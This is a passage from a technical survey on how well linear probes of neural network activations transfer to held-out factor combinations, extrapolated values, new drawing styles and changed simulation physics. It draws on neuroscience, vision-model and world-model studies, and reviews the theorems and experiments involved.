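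Ordinary cross-validated accuracy can be high when CCGP is at chance. Suppose the average activity in each of eight conditions is a random point in a space with one dimension per neuron. With enough neurons, a linear decoder can separate the eight points into any two groups of four. There are 35 such groupings, so 35 variables are decodable under ordinary cross-validation, most of them meaningless. CCGP is at chance for all of them, because the positions of the six training points give no information about the two held-out points. For their baseline, Bernardi and colleagues moved the conditions to random positions, kept the trial-to-trial noise similar, and recomputed CCGP.

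Ordinary decoding of context was about 90% accurate both in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in the second after an image appeared and in the anterior cingulate cortex just before the image. CCGP was at chance in the prefrontal case but about 80% in the cingulate case, a difference that could not be seen from the ordinary scores alone.

Bernardi and colleagues also tested the measure on an artificial network, where they knew which variables it had been trained to report. They trained it on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Afterwards, a linear decoder could read all 35 groupings of the digits from the last hidden layer almost perfectly, but only the two trained groupings had a CCGP significantly above the random baseline. This is the paper's clearest evidence that CCGP measures something that ordinary decoding does not.

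The evidence linking CCGP to behaviour is weaker. When the monkeys made errors, CCGP for context fell by 0.07 to 0.11 in all three recorded areas, which was statistically significant. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07, which was not. But the two measures fell by similar amounts in two of the areas, and the uncertainty was about three times as large for ordinary accuracy, so the data do not establish that CCGP tracks errors while ordinary accuracy does not.

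A variable can have a low CCGP even in an animal that performs the task well. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, studied two monkeys that followed a "stay" or "shift" rule signalled by four visual cues. The monkeys were equally accurate. While the cue was on the screen, the rule had the highest CCGP in one monkey. In the other, an ordinary decoder could read the rule, but the rule's CCGP was at chance, and the shape of the cue had the highest CCGP. The rule began to transfer in this monkey only after the cue disappeared. Fascianelli and colleagues suggest that this monkey responded to the cues as individual images, and they found matching differences in reaction times. The result of a transfer test can therefore depend on when the experimenter reads the activity and,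 in an artificial network, on which layer they read.

### A formula for the transfer error

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives the error of a shape probe fitted to red objects and tested on blue ones. Strictly, this tests the probe on a new colour rather than a new combination of familiar colours and shapes, but the encoder was trained on both colours.

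Let $\mu$ stand for the average activation vector of one kind of object. The direction from circles to squares is then

$$u_{\text{red}} = \mu_{\text{red square}} - \mu_{\text{red circle}}, \qquad u_{\text{blue}} = \mu_{\text{blue square}} - \mu_{\text{blue circle}}.$$

The cosine of the angle between these directions is

$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\|u_{\text{red}}\|\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}.$$

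If $\alpha = 1$, changing a circle into a square moves the activations in the same direction for both colours.

The probe's weight vector is $u_{\text{red}}$ scaled to length 1. To apply it to blue objects, Yang and colleagues first subtract the midpoint between the averages for blue squares and blue circles. These averages then lie at $+u_{\text{blue}}/2$ and $-u_{\text{blue}}/2$, so the probe's average score is $+\alpha\|u_{\text{blue}}\|/2$ for blue squares and $-\alpha\|u_{\text{blue}}\|/2$ for blue circles. Individual objects scatter around these averages. If the scatter in the scores is roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that a blue square scores below zero, and so counts as a circle, is

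$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By symmetry, the error for blue circles is the same.

Suppose that $\|u\|/2\sigma = 2$ for both colours and that the scatter is the same in every direction. A probe fitted and tested within one colour is then wrong 2.3% of the time, whatever $\alpha$ is. The transferred probe's error depends on the angle between the two directions:

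| $\alpha$ | Angle | Transfer error if $\|u\|/2\sigma = 2$ | Transfer error if $\|u\|/2\sigma = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 5.5% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 90° | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 120° | 84.1% | 97.7% |

The last column shows that high accuracy on the new colour doesn't establish that the encoder has one direction for shape. When the scatter is small, a probe can be right almost 98% of the time even if the two shape directions are 60° apart. An experimenter who wants to know the geometry should report $\alpha$ as well as accuracy.

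The formula can also overestimate the accuracy of a probe with a fixed threshold, because subtracting the blue midpoint adjusts the threshold to the new colour. Such a probe can fail even when $\alpha = 1$. Suppose that changing the colour from red to blue shifts every score by $2\sigma$ towards "square", and that $\|u\|/2\sigma$ is still 2. Blue squares then score $4\sigma$ on average, and the probe almost always classifies them correctly. But blue circles score 0 on average, so the probe misclassifies half of them, and its overall error is about 25%. In Bernardi and colleagues' geometric description, a decoder may fail to generalize if the four averages form a parallelogram instead of a rectangle, even though the coding directions are parallel.

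### How an interaction lowers α

To see why the shape direction might depend on colour, write $s = +1$ for squares and $-1$ for circles, and $c = +1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. Any set of four average activation vectors then has the form

$$\mu(s,c) = r_0 + s\,r_S + c\,r_C + sc\,r_{SC}.$$

The vector $r_S$ is the part of the code for shape that is the same in both colours, and $r_C$ is the corresponding part for colour. The last term is an interaction that separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. An additive representation has no such term, so each activation vector is a sum of one vector for the shape and one for the colour.

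Subtracting the average for circles from the average for squares gives $2r_S + 2r_{SC}$ for red objects and $2r_S - 2r_{SC}$ for blue ones. If $r_S$ and $r_{SC}$ are perpendicular, it follows that

$$\alpha = \frac{\|r_S\|^2 - \|r_{SC}\|^2}{\|r_S\|^2 + \|r_{SC}\|^2}.$$

With no interaction, $\alpha$ is 1. It falls to 0.5 if the interaction term has a third of the squared length of the shape term, and to 0 if the two terms are equally long. If there is an interaction but no shape term, $\alpha$ is $-1$, and a probe fitted to red objects gets blue ones systematically wrong.

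Yang and colleagues also derive how strong the interaction will be after training. In a two-layer linear network, this depends on the interactions in the inputs and in the training targets. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, $\alpha$ ends at 1. A linear network that learns separate labels for shape and colour will therefore end with a single shape direction, even if the two factors interact strongly in the pictures. This is not guaranteed in networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative activations to zero. In a convolutional network trained on 3D Shapes, $\alpha$ did not rise steadily during training and levelled off well below 1.

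The theory also predicts that some common nonlinearities weaken the alignment of shape directions. Yang and colleagues tested this in the language model Gemma 4 by removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the activations they measured. They used 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. Removing the nonlinearity raised $\alpha$ for all 18 language pairs. Probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

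### When transfer requires an additive representation

An additive representation makes transfer easier. Uselis and colleagues prove a result in the other direction, that reliable transfer to the whole grid requires an additive representation with perpendicular factors. They impose three conditions on the encoder and its probes:

- Divisibility: for every combination of values, there is some activation vector that the probes would label with that combination.
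- Transferability, described earlier: probes trained on any valid set of cells are right on every cell of the grid.
- Stability: probes trained on different valid sets give every input the same probabilities.

Transferability already implies divisibility, which Uselis and colleagues state separately because it shows how much room the activation space needs.

The theorem covers factors with two values each and linear probes trained by gradient descent on the standard cross-entropy loss. The valid training sets are either all sets of $2^{k-1}+1$ cells, just over half the grid, or all anchor sets of $1+k$ cells. Each cell has a single activation vector. If the three conditions hold, the vector for a cell with factor values $c_1, \dots, c_k$ is

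$$z_c = u_{1,c_1} + u_{2,c_2} + \dots + u_{k,c_k},$$

and the steps between the two values of different factors are perpendicular:

$$(u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1} - u_{j,0}) \quad \text{for } i \ne j.$$

The proof relies on this kind of training leading to a max-margin probe when the classes are separable. The probe can be scaled so that the examples nearest its boundary score $+1$ or $-1$. In an anchor set, only one cell differs from the others in shape. That cell is the only example of its class, so it must be among those nearest the boundary. Every cell in the grid is the differing cell in some anchor set, and stability means all these sets produce the same probe. So the shape score is exactly $+1$ for every cell with one shape and exactly $-1$ for every cell with the other, whatever the colour or size.

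The weights of a max-margin probe point along the shortest line between the two classes. Here that line runs from the lone cell to the nearest point among the others, which could in principle be a mixture of several cells. Uselis and colleagues rule out mixtures by checking the scores a mixture would get from the probes for colour, size and the other factors, so the nearest point must be the cell that differs from the lone cell only in shape. Changing the shape therefore adds the same vector in every part of the grid, which makes the representation additive. Since changing the colour doesn't change the shape score, the colour step must be perpendicular to the shape step.

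The converse also holds. Suppose the representation is additive and its steps are perpendicular. Any line from a mixture of squares to a mixture of circles is the shape step plus some combination of the other steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem it is at least as long as the shape step. Two cells that differ only in shape are that far apart, so if the training set contains such a pair, the probe will point along the shape step. The grid consists of $2^{k-1}$ such pairs, so any set of $2^{k-1}+1$ cells must contain at least one complete pair. For every factor, an anchor set contains a pair that differs only in that factor.

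In the transfer formula, additivity makes $\alpha$ equal to 1, and perpendicular steps keep a change of colour from shifting the shape probe's threshold. But $k$ perpendicular steps need at least $k$ dimensions, so a model that stores more features than it has dimensions (known as superposition) can't make all of their steps perpendicular.

If a probe trained on a valid set gets some cell wrong, the theorem's converse implies that the representation is not exactly additive with perpendicular factors. But a probe that passes one test meets only a small part of the theorem's conditions, which cover every valid training set and require identical probabilities throughout. Uselis and colleagues construct representations that are far from additive, yet linear probes can classify every cell correctly. A sum of one vector per factor value explains between 32% and 83% of their variance.

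### How close pretrained models come

Uselis and colleagues then measured how nearly additive existing vision models are. They tested CLIP and SigLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, and DINO models, which learn from pictures alone. The test pictures came from dSprites with added colours, from MPI3D, and from PUG-Animal, which contains rendered animals against different backgrounds.

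To estimate the vector for a factor value, such as "square", they averaged the centred activations of all pictures with that value. They then added up the vectors for each picture's values and compared the sum with its actual activations:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \left\|f(x_c) - \sum_i u_{i,c_i}\right\|^2}{\sum_c \left\|f(x_c) - \bar f\right\|^2},$$

where $f(x_c)$ is the activation vector for combination $c$ and $\bar f$ is the average. Before computing the score, they kept only the directions that the probes used and rescaled the activations so that no direction had more variance than another. Without the rescaling, a single strong factor can produce a high score. In one constructed example, the activations carried no information about the second of two factors, but the unscaled $R^2$ was still 0.991. Rescaling lowered it to 0.564.

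The pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and the randomly initialized ones between 0.12 and 0.42. Every pretrained model beat the random baseline on the same data set. But a score near 0.5 does not indicate a nearly additive representation, since the constructed example scored higher even with one of its factors missing.

The directions show a similar partial structure. Directions for the same factor had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.09 to 0.12 for different factors. In the random encoder, the similarity between factors averaged 0.32. Training therefore seems to bring the directions for different factors closer to perpendicular, as the theorem would suggest for a model that generalizes to new combinations.

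Uselis and colleagues also trained one linear probe per factor on 10% of all combinations and averaged the probes' accuracy on unseen ones. On all three data sets, the probes tended to be more accurate for models with a higher $R^2$. The trend persisted when they varied the share of combinations used for training, although it flattened where accuracy was close to perfect.

This correlation does not show that additivity improves accuracy, since a generally better model could score higher on both. The two scores are also not fully independent, because the experimenters computed $R^2$ using the probes' directions.

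The datasets also differed in how new the unseen combinations were. The survey's version of dSprites has 180,000 combinations, including 3 shapes and 10 colours. A random 10% of these contains about 600 examples of each pairing of shape and colour, so the probe was trained on every shape in every colour, and only the full combination of six values was new. PUG-Animal has 68 animals and 64 backgrounds, and each pairing of animal and background occurs in only nine combinations. The chance that a random 10% includes none of the nine is $0.9^9$, or about 39%. The results on PUG-Animal are therefore better evidence that additivity is associated with success on pairings absent from the probe's training data.

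### What a compositional split can miss

Performance on held-out combinations can also depend more on the read-out and the split than on the encoder. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, analyse this for kernel models, which include linear read-outs trained on fixed features. They assume an idealized representation in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

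For inputs with two components, $z_1$ and $z_2$, they prove that the read-out's answer on training data has the form

$$f = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2).$$

The last term, which is specific to each pair, lets the read-out fit any training data. For a pair absent from training, this term is missing and the output is just $f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$. With more than two components, the read-out can also use smaller combinations that appeared in training.

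A read-out of this kind can't generalize to new pairs if the designed variable is not a sum of separate contributions. For example, if the variable is whether two items belong to the same hidden group, a probe that has learned that A goes with B and B with C should conclude that A goes with C. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that read-outs of this kind can't do this, even when they fit all the training pairs. Failure on such a variable may therefore reflect the limits of the read-out, even if the encoder represents every item well.

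Even when the variable is a simple sum, the read-out can go wrong by giving some weight to the specific pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In their example, each component stands for a whole number from −4 to 4, the target is the sum of the two numbers, and the training set contains every pair that includes a 0. On new pairs, the prediction is the correct sum multiplied by

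$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S},$$

where $p$ is how many of the numbers appear in training alongside every other number (here only 0, so $p = 1$), and $S$ is the share of the representation devoted to each component. If each component has a share of 0.4, the remaining 0.2 represents the specific pair, and $m$ is $0.4/0.6$, or two thirds. The read-out then predicts 4 when the sum is 6.

The predictions in this example are perfectly correlated with the true values, but their $R^2$ is only $1 - (1/3)^2 \approx 0.89$. An experimenter who saw only that score might conclude that the encoder represents the numbers imprecisely. Plotting the predictions against the true values would reveal the constant factor. Training on more pairs brings $m$ closer to 1, and with $p = 3$ it is about 0.86. Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same compression in deep networks that added numbers shown as pairs of images,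 and showed that a similar leak can affect probes for a single component.

Their other failure comes from how the data are split. A context signal indicates which of two features determines the category, and each feature points to category 1 or category 2. The training set omits every input in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. In the remaining training data, the context alone predicts the right category two thirds of the time, but predicting from context this way is always wrong on the omitted inputs.

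The kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the held-out block, depending on how strongly they represented single components and combinations of them. That depended on the network's depth and type. When Lippl and Stachenfeld held out a smaller part of the block, context predicted only 9/16 of the training data, and a much wider range of models generalized. Deep networks trained on image versions of the task did worse than chance on the full block and better than chance on the smaller held-out parts. Holding out a block is therefore a severe test partly because it creates a shortcut that the full grid did not contain. A probe that fails may have learned that shortcut even though the encoder would have supported the correct rule.

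### Earlier benchmarks for disentanglement

Researchers studying disentangled representations, in which each factor has its own activations, already commonly tested models on held-out combinations. They hoped that separating the factors would help a model handle new combinations, but the results were inconsistent. Lippl and Stachenfeld cite some studies that found a benefit and others, including work by Schott and colleagues, that challenged it. Uselis and colleagues call the evidence mixed, citing a 2021 study by Montero and colleagues among others. They also describe a later study in which Abbasi and colleagues found that CLIP models with more disentangled representations were better at recognizing unusual pairings of attributes and objects.

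Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that the disagreement may come from how sensitive these tests are to small choices, since changing a network's depth or which cells are left out can turn complete success into complete failure. The disagreement may also arise because disentanglement is stricter than what a linear probe needs. Bernardi and colleagues point out that rotating all the activation vectors together does not change a linear decoder's CCGP. After such a rotation, every activation may respond to several factors at once, so individual activations no longer separate the factors, but a linear probe can still transfer to new combinations as well as before.

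## Testing on extrapolated values and changed environments

Held-out combinations contain only factor values that appeared in the probe's training data, whereas a test on extrapolated values uses new ones. Even in a perfectly additive representation, a new value contributes its own vector, which the vectors for the training values do not constrain. A probe can decode new values reliably only if the relationship fitted in training between the representation and the factor also holds outside the training range.

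### A straight line fitted to a circle

Suppose an encoder represents an angle $z$, in radians, with two activations, $\sin z$ and $\cos z$. The experimenter fits a linear probe by least squares to pictures with $z$ spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The fitted probe is

$$\hat z = 1.025\,\sin z,$$

with no weight on the cosine, which is the same for $z$ and $-z$. Inside the training range, this probe is never wrong by more than 0.01. At $z = 2$ it gives $1.025 \times 0.909 \approx 0.93$. It gives the same answer at $z \approx 1.14$, because the two angles have the same sine.

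The activations still determine $z$, because no two angles between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ share both a sine and a cosine. A nonlinear read-out, the two-argument arctangent, would return exactly 2. Widening the training range would not fully fix the linear probe, which explains only 61% of the variance in $z$ even when fitted to the full circle.

If one activation had been $z$ itself, the probe would have been perfect at every angle. Yet data from inside the range barely distinguish the two encodings. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit on how well any method can do so. Take two functions whose root-mean-square difference over the training window is $\epsilon$, and $n$ observations of one of them with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For at least one of the two functions, any rule for deciding which produced the data is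 right with probability at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right).$$

Between −0.5 and 0.5, $\sin z$ differs from the straight line $0.975z$ by about 0.003 on average. With 1,000 observations from that range and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, no method of choosing between the two functions from the data, including cross-validation, can be right more than 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

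Aguilar and colleagues also trained networks to compute $\sin x$ from examples between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. A network that received $x$ had an average error of 156% on the test range, while an identical network that received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ had an error of 0.3%. Both had errors of about 0.3% on the training range. Nothing in the first network's training data showed that the function repeats. A five-term polynomial stays within about 1% of $\sin x$ over the training range but reaches roughly 800 at $3\pi$, where the sine is 0.

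Even with suitable inputs, a fitted model can extrapolate poorly if it has the wrong form. In another experiment, the target was $x^2$, with training values of $x$ from 1 to 2 and test values up to 10. Taking logarithms turns this function into a straight line. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%, but TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, had an error of 85% because its predictions stayed within the range of the training targets. In a probing experiment, extrapolation likewise depends on whether the probe's linear form suits the inputs it receives from the encoder.

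### Conditions that guarantee extrapolation

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, state conditions under which they do match. An experimenter influences the latents $z$ through actions $a$, and the latents produce the input $x$:

$$z = Ma + v, \qquad x = g(z),$$

where $v$ is noise that does not depend on the action. The result requires the following:

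- The matrix $M$ has full row rank, so the actions can push the latents in every direction.
- The function $g$ is injective and differentiable, and its rate of change has an upper limit.
- The noise can take any value, and its distribution meets two smoothness conditions that normal noise satisfies.
- The training actions fill some region, however small, instead of consisting of a few isolated settings.
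- The encoder $f$ is also differentiable with a limited rate of change, and it maps the possible inputs one-to-one onto a space with as many dimensions as there are latents.
- For each training action, the encoder's average output is a linear function of that action.

Under these conditions $f(x) = Hz + c$, where $H$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ is a constant vector, so a linear probe can recover the latents at every value they take. An experimenter could find this probe even with labels from only a narrow range, because $d+1$ exact examples in general position determine it when there are $d$ latents.

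The condition on average outputs rules out encodings like the sine. With one latent, $M = 1$ and normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $\sin(a+v)$ is $e^{-\sigma^2/2}\sin a$. The noise reduces the amplitude, but the average is still not linear in $a$.

Saengkyongam and colleagues trained autoencoders with a penalty that enforces this condition. As they strengthened the effect of the actions, the $R^2$ of a linear probe for the true latents approached 1. Ordinary autoencoders scored much lower. In a further test, they trained on actions between −1 and 1 and tested on actions between −3 and −1. Predictions of an outcome from the learned representation were about as accurate as those from the true latents.

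Because the noise can take any value, the encoder's training data already include every value of the latents, and only the actions go outside their training range. The theorem therefore covers a probe fitted on a narrow range of values if the encoder was trained on a wide one, but it does not cover an encoder that was never trained on large values.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study autoencoders that reconstruct a picture as a sum of separate pictures, one for each object. They prove that such an autoencoder also draws new combinations of familiar latent values correctly if it reproduces the training pictures exactly, the true pictures have the same additive form, each object's contribution is sufficiently nonlinear, and the training latents form a connected region. In their experiment,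 two balls moved up and down but were never both in the upper half of the training pictures. The additive autoencoder could draw both balls in the upper half, but one without the additive form could not. The theorem does not cover values outside the training range, such as a ball higher than any in training. Lachapelle and colleagues also point out that separating the latents correctly on the training data does not guarantee correct behaviour elsewhere unless the form of the model is restricted.

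*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) guarantees predictions for some unseen perturbations, including some beyond the training range. The perturbation must be a linear combination of observed ones and have a linear effect on the latents. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a common account of such results. Two models that agree on the observed conditions also agree on a new one exactly when the equations linking their latents still hold there. Each model's assumptions have to establish that they do.

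### Range tests on trained models

Pretrained encoders have no such guarantee, so experimenters have to test them. Before SVG-World, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-Faces, a set of drawings of a smiling face with 15 adjustable latents. They fitted probes to DINOv3 using part of one latent's range and tested the probes on values outside that part.

Beyond the training range, the probe for face radius had an $R^2$ of 0.96 on the pretrained network and 0.20 on the random-initialization baseline. Radius probes on both networks were accurate on familiar data, so the difference appeared only outside that range. For skin hue, the correlation between predicted and true values on familiar data was 0.93 for the pretrained network, but $R^2$ was negative for both networks once the test data differed. Hue is circular, with its highest and lowest values meeting at red, and even on familiar data the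 predictions deviated from the true values near both ends of the scale. This is much like the sine example. The random network did better in every test of skin saturation, so an encoder that is better overall does not necessarily extrapolate better on every variable.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from the activations of Llama 2 models. To test extrapolation, they left out of the probes' training data all the examples from one area, such as a country, or one period, such as a century, and tested the probes on those examples. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance. The probes tended to put the held-out places in the right direction relative to the rest of the map, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the models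 had learned their own layout, and that the probes had partly memorized how to convert it into human coordinates.

Holding out a region tests extrapolation only if the region is at the edge of the map. A country in the middle has places from the training data on all sides, so its latitudes and longitudes each occur in that data and only their combination is new. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest applying their measures, including transfer across conditions, to these probes for space and time.

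### Changing the drawing style

A changed environment can keep every latent variable within the range seen in training and alter only how the program draws it. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) analyses a similar case with two latent variables, one that determines the answer (such as the species of an animal) and one that affects only style (such as lighting or camera angle). Recovering the first is enough to predict the answer in an unseen style, but extrapolation fails if that style makes the animal unrecognizable.

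SVG-World makes this kind of change with its two drawing styles. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each style. They fitted linear probes for the positions of the people and animals on one style, tested them on the other, and averaged the results for both directions. These are the mean correlations between predicted and true positions for DINOv3, using its activations averaged over the whole picture:

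| Network | Same style | Other style |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Random weights | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Both networks lose accuracy, and the gap between them stays at about 0.4. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that the contribution of pretraining does not depend on the style. Animal positions transfer best, with an average correlation of 0.76, even though the animals differ between the two styles. The random network's correlations for animal positions are zero or negative.

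Tuning a probe on familiar data can make it transfer worse. The correlations in the table come from probes with a fixed penalty that keeps their weights small. When the researchers instead chose the penalty by cross-validation on data in the original style, the pretrained network's $R^2$ in that style rose from 0.82 to 0.93, but its correlation in the other style fell from 0.65 to 0.57.

#### Calibrating a transferred probe

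Before testing, Kutluozen and colleagues centred the activations by subtracting each style's mean. A new style can add a constant vector to every activation, which would shift every prediction by the same amount. Centring removes that shift without using any labels from the new style, so the test measures whether the probe's direction still tracks position.

Centring does not correct a change of scale. Correlation ignores scale, but $R^2$ does not. On a different set of DINOv3 activations (a single summary vector called the CLS token), the transferred probes had an $R^2$ of −58.8, so their mean squared error was about 60 times the variance of the true positions. To see how this can happen with a positive correlation, suppose the predictions have the right mean, a correlation of $\rho$ with the true values, and a spread $s$ times as wide. Then

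$$R^2 = 2\rho s - s^2.$$

The mean correlation for these activations was about 0.46. If scale were the only other problem, an $R^2$ of −58.8 would mean that the predictions were spread about eight times as widely as the true values.

The researchers then rescaled the outputs using half of the scenes in the new style. This raised $R^2$ to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for random weights. By the formula, the best scale is $s = \rho$, which gives an $R^2$ of $\rho^2$. The mean correlations in the two directions were 0.38 and 0.53, and their squares are 0.15 and 0.28, close to the recalibrated scores. Recalibration makes the predictions usable but cannot improve the correlation. The same activations had an $R^2$ of 0.91 within one style, so most of the accuracy was lost when the style changed.

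Rescaling uses labels from the new environment, so the recalibrated score is not strictly a transfer score. However, rescaling adjusts far fewer parameters than refitting the probe, which would change 768 weights for each latent. An experimenter should report the correlation, the raw $R^2$ and the recalibrated $R^2$ separately to help distinguish a probe with the wrong scale from one with the wrong direction.

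#### Transfer from untrained networks

The gap between trained and random weights also varies by encoder. On the CLS activations, the three sizes of DINOv3 had cross-style correlations of 0.46 to 0.48, and their random versions had 0.06 to 0.10. CLIP scored 0.34 with training and 0.31 without. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, scored 0.27 with training and 0.46 without, about the same as pretrained DINOv3.

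One possible explanation is that both styles place corresponding objects in the same positions. A network that preserves the rough arrangement of the pixels could then support transfer without having learned anything about people or animals. Kutluozen and colleagues did not test this, but the scores show that transfer across styles needs a random-initialization baseline as much as ordinary accuracy does.

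### Changing the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) changed the physical parameters of simulated worlds in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, which shares two authors with the SVG-World paper. They trained networks only to predict the next state of a fluid, froze them, and fitted a linear probe for the fluid's total internal energy. The probe applied the same weights to the activations at every point of the simulation grid and summed the results. The test simulations used conditions that neither the network nor the probe had been trained on.

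The table shows average percentage errors for the network that gave the best probe in each simulation, and for networks that the researchers fine-tuned by retraining all their weights to predict the energy.

| Simulation | New conditions | Correlation, frozen network | Error, frozen network | Error, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent layer of cooling gas | 9 cooling rates | 0.83 | 37% | 41% |
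| Outer layers of a red supergiant star | 3 stages of the star's evolution | 0.91 | 18% | 21% |
| Supernova | 27 surroundings with different gas | about 0.2 | 140% | 18% |

To find out what the probes had computed, Internò and colleagues searched for short formulas that matched their outputs. For the gas layer they found $E \approx 1.48P$, where $E$ is energy density and $P$ is pressure. The true relation in that simulation is $E = 1.5P$.

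This is weaker evidence of learned physics than it appears, because pressure is one of the network's inputs. A probe of the same form could compute the energy from the raw inputs by summing the pressure over all grid points and multiplying by 1.5. The study's raw-input baseline had a correlation of only 0.32, but it fitted separate weights for every grid point using simulations from only nine runs. The study also lists no baseline for a randomly initialized network. The result shows that energy can still be decoded at new cooling rates, but it doesn't show that training made this possible.

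For the red supergiant, the formula was $E \approx 1.45P + 0.42\rho v_r^2$, where $\rho$ is the density of the gas and $v_r$ its speed towards or away from the centre. Internò and colleagues interpret the second term as a correction for the energy of convection and note that it has the right units. But internal energy does not include the energy of the gas's overall motion, so the term could also be an error that correlates with the target in these simulations.

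#### The supernova case

In the supernova simulations, the networks predicted even the next state poorly, and the linear probe failed too. Fine-tuning appeared to fix the problem. In surroundings that neither the network nor the read-out had been trained on, the error was 65% after retraining only the last layer and 18% after retraining the whole network.

Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the network to compute energy and did not measure what the network already represented. This is the study's most useful result for anyone designing a probe. The fine-tuned read-out passed an out-of-distribution test, but fine-tuning had already changed the network under investigation.

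The linear probe's failure is harder to interpret. Internò and colleagues derive an upper bound on a probe's error that increases with the network's prediction error and with how sharply the target curves as a function of the physical state. In the supernova simulation, energy comes from tables that describe matter under extreme conditions, not from a simple multiple of pressure. A linear probe might therefore have done badly even on a network that predicted the explosion well.

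### The dispute over orbits

The same study challenges an earlier result from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on the paths of orbiting planets. The models predicted the paths well, but when adapted to new physics tasks, they consistently failed to apply Newtonian mechanics and behaved as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for each task. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa frames the question as whether such models have moved from good predictions to a model of the world, as people often do.

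A model's activations and the state of a solar system are different kinds of object, so Vafa and colleagues compared them through the functions that the model tends to learn, rather than with an ordinary probe. In their "inductive bias probe", defined in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they adapt the model to many small synthetic data sets, each consistent with the proposed laws, and examine how the adapted models extrapolate. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour functions that depend on the Newtonian state.

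Internò and colleagues replicated the orbital experiment with a network of 109 million parameters and argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. On 50 test sets with new conditions, a linear probe on the frozen network predicted the force on the planet with a correlation of 0.91. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Speed and distance from the star also became harder to read from the activations, but mass did not. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, although the original training data covered a wide range of masses.

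Several details weaken the case for the frozen network. Internò and colleagues chose the layer to probe by comparing layers on the same 50 test sets, so 0.91 is the best layer's score and is probably somewhat too high. They say the probe recovers Newton's inverse-square law, but the formula they selected is the sum of a term in $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance, and a residual made of sine functions. In a simpler formula they also list, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, the force grows with distance.

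On the real solar system, the probe did well for most planets but had a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus. For Uranus the correlation was about 0.8, but the average error was about 70%, a calibration problem like the one in SVG-World. The fine-tuned network did worse, with a correlation of about −0.9 for Jupiter.

There is also a question about what a readable force would establish. For positions $x_{t-1}$, $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ at three successive moments, separated by a short time $\Delta t$,

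$$x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1} \approx (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{F}{m},$$

where $F$ is the force on the planet and $m$ is its mass. A network that predicts the next position accurately needs some representation of $x_{t+1}$. If it keeps the recent positions as well, a linear probe could get the force on a planet of known mass from these alone, even if the network had only learned to continue ellipses.

The two findings are therefore compatible. A linear probe can read the force from a frozen network, as Internò and colleagues found, even if the network does not rely on Newtonian mechanics when it learns a new task, as Vafa and colleagues found. The first result concerns whether the force can be read from the network, and the second is closer to whether the network uses it. The narrow fine-tuning data are a serious objection to the second result, and a fair test would repeat the fine-tuning with stars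 of many masses.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts that the original transformer failed to learn a Newtonian model, but attributes the failure to how the network was set up. Dividing space into discrete tokens can separate points that are physically close, so the paper has the network predict positions as continuous numbers. It also trains the network to tolerate noise. According to Internò and colleagues, the paper also limits how much of the past the network can use, and transformers with all of these changes learn Newtonian physics almost perfectly.

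### What each shift keeps and what it breaks

| Shift | Stays the same | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out combination | Each single value and the drawing program | Correlations between factors in the probe's training data |
| Extrapolated value | The drawing program | The match between the probe and an encoding that is only locally straight |
| New drawing style | The latents and their true values | Links to particular colours, textures or outlines, and often the scale of the activations |
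| New physical parameter | The laws of the simulation | Relations between quantities that held only at the old parameter values |
| New pattern of correlations | The way the program draws each factor | Any shortcut whose relation to the variable has changed |

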